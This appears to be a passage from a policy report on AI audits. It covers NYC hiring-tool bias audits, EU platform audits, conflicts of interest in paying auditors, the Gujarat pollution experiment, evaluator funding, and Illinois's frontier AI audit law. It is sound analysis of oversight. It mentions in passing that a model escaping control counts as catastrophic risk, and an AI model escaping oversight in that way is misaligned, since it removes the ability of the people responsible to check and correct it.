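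Missing data was the most common weakness in the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they included. The researchers usually knew how many people had missing data but not how many of those advanced, so they calculated the possible ratios if anywhere from none to all of them did. In the earlier example, if all 40 unrecorded applicants were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.14. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

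Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That is still large enough that a reader should not rely on a published 0.85 without knowing how many applicants it leaves out.

Some figures had almost nothing to do with real applicants. The law allows "test data" where an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of these audits used fake scores from a random-number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough of them the ratios will come out near 1 however biased the real tool is. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

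Real records can also mislead, because an auditor may pool them from several employers that use the same tool. An employer with 500 applicants in a pool of 50,000 contributes 1% of the data, so its own treatment of women would barely affect the result. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools sold by HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. A job seeker comparing two of these employers might have seen the same numbers for both.

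Readers would also struggle to tell what an audit covered. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which jobs the employer used the tool for, and in 86% they could not find the date of first use, which the law requires. Some employers posted each year's report at the same web address as the last, so the old figures disappeared.

Companies still made large claims. One seller wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor must have used its own.

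### How the city enforces the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In June 2025, its then commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

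That December, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers called the city's 311 information line to make test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. If most complaints get lost, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know it assessed them.

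The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so neither review could detect an employer that had ignored the law altogether. The companies reviewed were presumably among the more willing to comply.

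The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, technical help with reviewing audits and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But it would not investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or commit to investigating all of the Comptroller's potential violations. The biggest gap in enforcement therefore remains, because an employer that publishes nothing is the least likely to attract a complaint.

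The department has become more aggressive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The department is better placed to enforce Local Law 144 than it was in 2025, but a very unfair tool can still comply with that law.

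### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act regulates how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year and take measures to reduce them. Such risks include harm to fundamental rights and the spread of disinformation. The assessment must cover algorithms, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

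Under Article 37, each company must also hire an independent auditor at least once a year to judge whether it has met its obligations. The company must give the auditor all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, explains that more detailed rules from the European Commission require the auditor to analyse whether the company assessed its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This duty is much broader than calculating the ratio of two rates, as New York requires, because the auditor must judge matters such as whether a platform has done enough to protect elections.

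The Act defines independence more fully than New York does. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. ForHumanity's ban is stricter because it covers every other service, whereas the EU rule would allow an accountancy firm that handles a platform's taxes to audit its risk assessment. The company must also verify its auditor's competence and independence itself, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* notes.

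The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation and on the service as a whole. If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures. The company then publishes a report on how it has responded. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) describes this follow-up as part of a cycle in which the company corrects its failings and an auditor checks again. New York has no similar follow-up for an employer with a bad ratio.

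### Results of the first two rounds

The first 19 services published their audits at the end of 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 results as negative, including those in which the auditor only qualified its opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the negative share at 84%, or 16 of 19. In the second round, published in 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat received the only fully positive one, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, so it has some interest in how people judge these audits.

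The results look much better obligation by obligation.

| Opinion on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A platform can meet most of its obligations and still get a negative overall opinion, because one failure is usually enough. If a platform had 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. As with ForHumanity's certificates, readers can learn little from the overall opinion about how badly a platform did.

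The verdict also depends on the auditor's approach. In the second round, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram, faced with the same difficulty, gave no overall opinion.

KPMG sees steady improvement from one round to the next. That may be right, but the second round included services that were not in the first. The percentages in each column also add up to 100, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Leaving these out could exaggerate the improvement if auditors withhold judgement where the problems are. Suppose an auditor fails a platform on 10 of 100 obligations, and a year later declines to judge five of those 10. The failure rate drops from 10% to about 5% even if the platform has changed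 nothing.

Auditors withheld judgement on some of the most important duties. KPMG reports that auditors could not reach conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation for several social media services because of the Commission's investigations. Temu and XNXX, which also had to be audited, had published no audits by December 2025.

### What researchers criticise

Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, found them long, repetitive and "not very ambitious". The accountancy firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the central ones on risk. It said it could not be sure whether Facebook complied because the Commission's investigations might turn up contrary evidence. EY also said Facebook had cooperated fully, so the missing conclusions were not due to withheld records. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok.

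Nothing in Article 37 exempts a provision from audit because a regulator is investigating it, and the provisions under investigation are the ones on which the public most needs an outside view. An auditor does have some reason to be cautious, since it would look foolish if it passed a company that the Commission fined a month later. The Act also allows an auditor to give no opinion when it cannot reach one, as long as it explains why. But FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence that they were "robust and effective". EY could have done the same and warned readers that the Commission might know more.

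Holznagel's second complaint is about the audit criteria. The Act requires platforms to act "without undue delay" and to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, but both terms need interpretation. For its criteria, EY usually copied the legal text and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded "opinions of legal interpretation". Facebook takes "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when it handles users' complaints. It treats illegal posting as frequent from seven violations in a year, which bring a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this definition of "frequently" surprisingly generous to offenders, but found no case in which EY told Facebook that a definition was wrong.

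The Commission's rules are partly to blame because they direct auditors to draw on the company's "benchmarks" when setting criteria. Holznagel reads "benchmarks" as covering only how a company measures its performance, since otherwise the company would decide what the law requires of it. Auditors who interpret the law themselves might get it wrong or disagree with each other. Holznagel would accept that risk, which seems better than letting each platform set the criteria for its own audit.

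EY's testing was also thin. It inspected one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, and it did not describe trying different devices, dummy accounts or large numbers of reports. This may explain why EY did not object to how Facebook lets users turn off recommendations based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that the setting did not last, which an auditor could have discovered by using it for a while.

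EY mostly checked the procedure behind YouTube's risk assessment. It inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for the scores, but does not appear to have judged the risks itself. The committee that rated employment gaps a low risk could pass an audit of this kind. EY also looked at the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that the main parameters matched the public description. But it declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

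Other writers see more value in the exercise. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis yet of the largest platforms, which is a low bar because nobody had required such reports before. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round audits as a possible answer to the long-standing problem that outsiders cannot rely on the figures platforms publish about themselves. Solarova and Pecher (2026) studied how auditors checked three rules on algorithms, covering the profiling of minors, recommender systems and advertising based on sensitive data, and observed that little was known about whether such audits work. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) argues that, without shared standards, the audits will be credible only if auditors use transparent, evidence-based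 methods. The one EY submission inspected falls well short of that standard.

### A narrow figure and a broad duty

| | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that decide their tool is covered | Services that the Commission has designated |
| What the auditor assesses | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with each obligation, including risk management |
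| What the auditor can see | Often only the data that the seller will release | All relevant data, including data on algorithms |
| What the auditor reports | Rates and ratios, with no verdict required | An opinion on each obligation and on the whole service |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | Recommendations and a public response |
| How a company can avoid scrutiny | Decide that the tool is not covered, or publish nothing | Have the auditor adopt its own definitions |

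The EU's clearest advantage is its list of covered companies, which let KPMG name the two services that had not published an audit. Wright and colleagues had no such list for New York, so they could not tell whether any employer without a published audit had broken the law. New York could fix much of this by making employers register their tools with the city, including tools they consider exempt, and by keeping all the audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such a central collection.

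Outsiders can check the arithmetic in New York's audits, which is an advantage over the EU's. Employers had to publish counts, including the number of applicants with missing data, so Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios and show how far off they might be. Outsiders can't do the same with EY's opinion that YouTube appropriately assessed a risk. They can only object, as Holznagel does, that the auditor describes too little of its work.

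EU auditors said no more about the algorithms than New York auditors did, although they were entitled to far more evidence. The New York auditors had to argue with software sellers over spreadsheets, while EY, one of the EU auditors, read some of YouTube's code. But access is of limited use if the auditor's contract excludes interpreting the law and the auditor disclaims any opinion on the algorithms. Lawmakers who want such opinions, including those now writing rules for frontier developers, will probably have to require them explicitly.

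The EU auditors were most willing to fail companies on concrete duties. The provision with the most negative opinions in the second round requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about a report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found negative opinions on it in 43% of the audit reports. An auditor can check compliance by sampling messages and looking at the dates, much as ForHumanity would want. Auditors gave no negative opinions on the transparency and user-choice rules for recommender systems, and they often gave comments or no conclusion on the broader duty to manage risk.

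Even the concrete duties depend on someone deciding what "promptly" means. The EU audits have at least made some of the companies' definitions public. Facebook had to disclose its 72-hour limit for complaints, so the Commission can now tell it that the limit is too long, and next year's auditor can hold it to a shorter one.

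## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Meta hired EY to audit Facebook under a contract that excluded legal interpretation, and it can hire another firm for the next audit. Most companies that commission an AI audit can also change auditors. They can get a lenient report without bribing anyone, because the auditor knows the company will decide whether to hire it again.

### What strictness costs an auditor

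The company has several chances to favour a lenient auditor. It can invite firms to bid and ask how each would interpret the criteria. It then picks one, negotiates the scope and fee, and later decides whether to renew the contract. A firm that has been strict with one client may also lose invitations to bid from other companies.

In an example with invented figures, an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one client. Each year the client is 90% likely to renew if the auditor is lenient and 60% likely if it is strict. With a renewal probability of *r*, the contract lasts another *r* / (1 − *r*) years on average, which is nine years for a lenient auditor and one and a half for a strict one. The strict auditor therefore makes $750,000 less profit on average. If a wrong certificate would cost the auditor $5 million in damages, strictness is more profitable only if the chance of having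 to pay them is above 15%.

A large accountancy firm could easily survive losing one client. But many AI assessors are small and may come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* points out (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Some of the assessors' staff may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, and they usually can't sell those shares for some time.

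The company can get a lenient result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a company, and their judgements are independent. If the company sounded out all five before signing with one, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that would pass it.

### Leniency without fraud

Competition for the contract tends to narrow the scope. An auditor who wants to examine a hiring company's chat assistant as well as its ranking model has to charge for the extra work, so a firm that examines only the ranking model can bid less. The criteria also leave room for leniency, because ForHumanity's auditors decide whether evidence is "sufficient" and can resolve every doubt in the client's favor without lying.

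Auditors can also soften their reports for reasons other than payment. METR took no money from the four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it disclosed that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its information. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

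METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim it could not defend is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons between developers is a bigger loss. In the *Gender Shades* retest, Microsoft's low error rate made Amazon's high one hard to excuse, and a customer choosing between two developers would want similar evidence about safety.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Paying evaluators from another source would not change this as long as the developer controls access.

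### Enron and the American response

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a conflict of interest because it also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a client. It put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit overseer, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, note that three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, which Congress did not adopt. The Act dealt with the consulting fees that had tied Andersen to Enron, but companies went on paying their own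 auditors, so an auditor can still lose the audit fee by being strict.

Duflo and colleagues also cite research on credit ratings, which usually come from agencies that the rated company pays. One study compared such an agency with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the idea that fees bias ratings, but the researchers could not assign agencies at random, whereas Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors in India.

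### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

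Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
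3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the old system underreported pollution. Only 7% of their readings for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit, while 59% of repeat measurements at the same plants did. Auditors also reported 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. Readings just under the limit were presumably less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones.

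Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The four changes cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, with most of the reduction in water pollution. This figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could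 be due to chance.

The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

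Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not establish how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers put the costs at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call both figures tentative. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges repeating the measurements might collude with the auditors.

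### What carries over to AI

The package should transfer best to AI audits that produce a number someone else can measure again. For example, a second firm could recalculate a New York employer's impact ratios. It would have to draw its own sample from the employer's records, because checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal whether the first auditor had picked favorable records. Similarly, an evaluator could rerun a developer's test on the same version of a model.

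The finding about prices also applies to AI audits. If an auditor charges less than the required tests cost to run, it probably isn't doing them all. A regulator could look for prices this low without knowing much about AI.

Repeat checks would be much less useful for a judgement such as whether a developer has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe. Two careful teams could disagree, and nobody has a way to measure which was right. Paying auditors to agree with the second team would reward them for guessing its opinion, and they would still earn the bonus if both teams missed the same problem.

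An auditor who does few audits is also less likely to be checked. Under the new system in Gujarat, an auditor who made ten visits had an 89% chance that at least one would be checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an evaluator that audits one frontier developer a year would have only a 20% chance of being checked that year. Regulators could repeat more of the audits, but redoing an investigation that took months might cost as much as the original. Random assignment would also be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the sampled plants in the first year, but only a handful of evaluators are qualified to audit frontier developers, and several of them have ties to the developers.

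### ForHumanity's fee rule and its own income

ForHumanity's rule that an auditor may take only "reasonable audit fees" from a client would have ruled out Andersen's consulting income. But the client still chooses the auditor and can switch to another for the next audit, and ForHumanity's audit manual does not set a figure for "reasonable". The rule is meant to prevent excessive fees, but Gujarat's auditors often charged too little to do the job. A minimum fee or number of hours might do more good.

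ForHumanity earns money from licences and training. Auditors, advisers, software sellers and commercial teachers need a licence to use its criteria in their business, and they owe ForHumanity fees when they earn revenue from the criteria. People who want to become certified auditors also pay. The licence terms are the same for everyone, and even a large audit firm can't negotiate different ones.

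This income depends on how many audits take place rather than on who passes them, so ForHumanity has little financial reason to favour a particular company. But it has a reason to want its schemes to be popular, and few companies would volunteer for one that almost nobody could pass. It would also gain if governments made audits compulsory, as it urges them to do.

ForHumanity also inspects certification bodies' reports and working papers, and chooses which ones to see. This is a useful check, but inspectors who read the papers don't measure the system again, whereas the colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The bodies that ForHumanity inspects are also its paying customers.

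### Who funds AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that organisations that assess AI were generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, have made opposite choices about whether to accept those payments.

METR relies on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding.

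METR still accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models, for research as well as evaluations. This is worth real money, and a company could withdraw it. Barnes listed it among METR's conflicting incentives.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as assessors do in established industries. It generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on its findings, and it also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

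In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised money from venture investors and is developing software that monitors AI coding agents. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, so it could sell software to a developer while evaluating that developer's models. ForHumanity would not let an auditor do this. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the company's mission first.

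AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, is also helping to develop standards for them. Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives. AVERI's founder, Brundage, welcomed them as people who "know where the bodies are buried". METR would have to refuse donations from the current employees. Another AVERI donor is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes AI standards and would benefit if auditors checked companies against them.

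Evaluators also differ in how much they disclose about their funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's about page names many donors but gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell how much of its budget any one of them provides.

Philanthropic funding can also influence evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. A donor who fears a catastrophe may be more interested in alarming findings than reassuring ones, which would push evaluators in the opposite direction from a developer's fees.

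People also move between the organisations involved. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Careers like this are a good way to learn the field, but they make it hard to assemble a panel of evaluators with no ties to the developers or to one another.

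Developers still choose their own auditors. Anthropic picked Accenture and pays it, and OpenAI picked the four assessors it signed in November. As Mowshowitz observes, nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, so the assessors could either accept its terms or not take part.

### The case for company-paid audits

A company can hire an auditor quickly and look for one that understands its systems. Anthropic named Accenture's AI business six days after Amodei's essay, while a government department would probably still have been preparing a tender at that point.

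Fees can also pay for expertise that donations may not cover, and an underfunded evaluator may miss faults even if it is independent. Barnes says that METR has to compete for staff with the developers, whose pay offers have risen steeply, and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. Apollo Research expects demand for evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply.

Defenders of company-paid audits also argue that an auditor known for passing everyone should eventually lose business, because a certificate is valuable only if readers trust it. Fortune suggests that large customers, insurers and investors may all come to demand audits, and they would have good reason to reject a worthless one. But they would have to tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is difficult until something goes wrong. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to build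 a reputation for leniency, because the factories hired them.

Liability can discourage lenient audits when reputation doesn't. In the earlier example, a 15% chance of paying $5 million cancelled the profit from being lenient. Real penalties may deter less. A small evaluator with $1 million in the bank cannot pay $5 million unless it is insured, and a rejected job applicant would have to discover that an audit existed before suing over it.

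Letting a company pay its own auditor seems easiest to defend when the company volunteers for the audit to persuade well-informed customers. Workday's larger customers, for example, can question its assessors' reports and buy from someone else if the answers are poor. The arrangement is harder to defend when the law requires an audit and the company only wants a certificate, as in Gujarat.

### Seven remedies

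Each of the usual remedies reduces the auditor's dependence on the client or makes it visible, but also makes the audit depend more on someone else.

| Remedy | What it fixes | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can see a tie and allow for it | On readers who notice it and can judge its effect |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors cannot go straight to a job with a client, or come straight from one | On the few experts without recent ties to a developer |
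| Rotation | No auditor can count on keeping a client indefinitely | On the company's staff, who must explain its systems to each newcomer |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | On the regulator, which decides whom to approve |
| Levy or pooled fund | The client cannot withhold the fee after a strict report | On whoever runs the fund |
| Insurers as buyers | The buyer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | On what the insurance covers |
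| Public auditors | The auditor has no paying client | On the government and its budget |

Disclosing an auditor's ties to the company it audits takes little effort and could start at once, and Brundage and colleagues want to make it mandatory. Disclosure is less useful when readers can't tell how a tie has changed the report. For example, METR's readers know that it left out some unflattering claims, but not which ones.

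Cooling-off periods are harder to adopt because so few people are qualified to audit. Brundage and colleagues would apply them to people moving from developers to auditors and back, but they also estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. A long ban would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing, while a ban of a few months would do little about conflicts of interest from friendships or unsold shares.

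Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating auditors, citing the rules for companies listed in the UK. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its audits were still unreliable. Auditors who reached the limit had to find another factory to hire them, so they still had reason to be known as lenient. Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has built up. If an auditor needs a year to understand a frontier developer's systems, it would spend a third of a three-year term learning them.

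The evidence is strongest for having a regulator assign auditors. It comes from Gujarat, although assignment was introduced there alongside three other changes. The regulator would need a list of competent auditors and would have to match them to the work, so that a specialist in biological weapons isn't assigned to audit hiring software. A government eager to attract AI investment might also fill the list with lenient firms.

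Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a developer's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. The upper figure is a quarter of what Anthropic plans to spend on embedded evaluation in an average year.

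They propose that the Frontier Model Forum start it, which is an awkward choice because the Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. A developer could also stop paying after a bad report if contributions were voluntary. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a large expansion of auditing.

Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The TÜV inspection system is a good precedent. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. But a boiler explosion is a local accident, whereas Koivula and Tlaie concede that the risks of general-purpose AI may be systemic and global. An insurer also has no direct stake in losses above its policy limit.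 If it covers up to $100 million, it loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 billion one. Some insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, and they would have no reason to pay for audits of risks they don't cover.

Public auditors already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. No developer can cut the institute's funding over a harsh report, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased models. Ministers who want those developers to build offices and data centres in Britain may also prefer tactful reports.

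Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to combine several changes to how auditors are hired, paid and checked. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If the client still does the hiring, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the checks. If the fee doesn't cover the work, an assigned auditor may skip the measurements. Auditors of frontier AI would also need a right of access. Without it, they would still depend on the developer's goodwill, whoever paid them.

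New York City would be a sensible place to try these measures together. The city would first have to find out which employers are covered. It could then charge each one a flat fee, assign the auditors, and have a second firm repeat one audit in five from the employer's own records.

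## Laws that require audits and rules for auditors

The new laws on AI audits all leave the choice of auditor to the company, unlike the Gujarat experiment, which took that choice away. They differ more in what they require of auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers but has no list of approved auditors. California is setting up a register of auditors but does not appear to require any developer to hire one. Virginia is studying licences. The EU AI Act provides for approved assessors but lets most companies with high-risk systems assess themselves. Separately, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

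| | Illinois | California | White House accord | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Apparently nobody yet | The six companies that signed | Makers of some biometric systems, and of products that already need outside approval |
| Against what | The Act's requirements and the developer's own safety framework | Standards still to come | Whether the company's controls work | The Act's rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight |
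| By whom | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | A body that a national authority has approved |
| With what access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Left to the standards | Not specified | Documents and data, and the model itself as a last resort |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Not yet settled | Nothing required | For biometric systems, usually a copy of the certificate |
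| What happens to a bad auditor | No penalty under the Act | Earlier drafts provided for complaints and suspension | Nothing | Fines and loss of approval |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither required an annual audit. The bill had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

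The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and risks from using its models internally. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.

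The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If it set one so high that no model could reach it, the auditor might still have to report that the developer had complied. But the same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. On a plain reading, the auditor has to check those statements too, which could be the most demanding part of the job.

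The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escapes control. Like the California and New York laws, the Act therefore leaves out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

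Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether a consultancy that helped design the developer's controls would. The Act has no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years an auditor can audit the same developer. Its rules are looser for the auditor's staff than for the firm. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Act does not disqualify them for having one.

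The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has written an equivalent set for judging how well a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk.

The auditor's right to "materials" covers documents and records, including the full versions of anything the developer redacts before publishing. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The Act does not mention interviews or tests of the model, so a developer could refuse both and argue that it had met its duty. But if that evidence was necessary, an auditor who followed the accountants' rules could not then give a clean conclusion.

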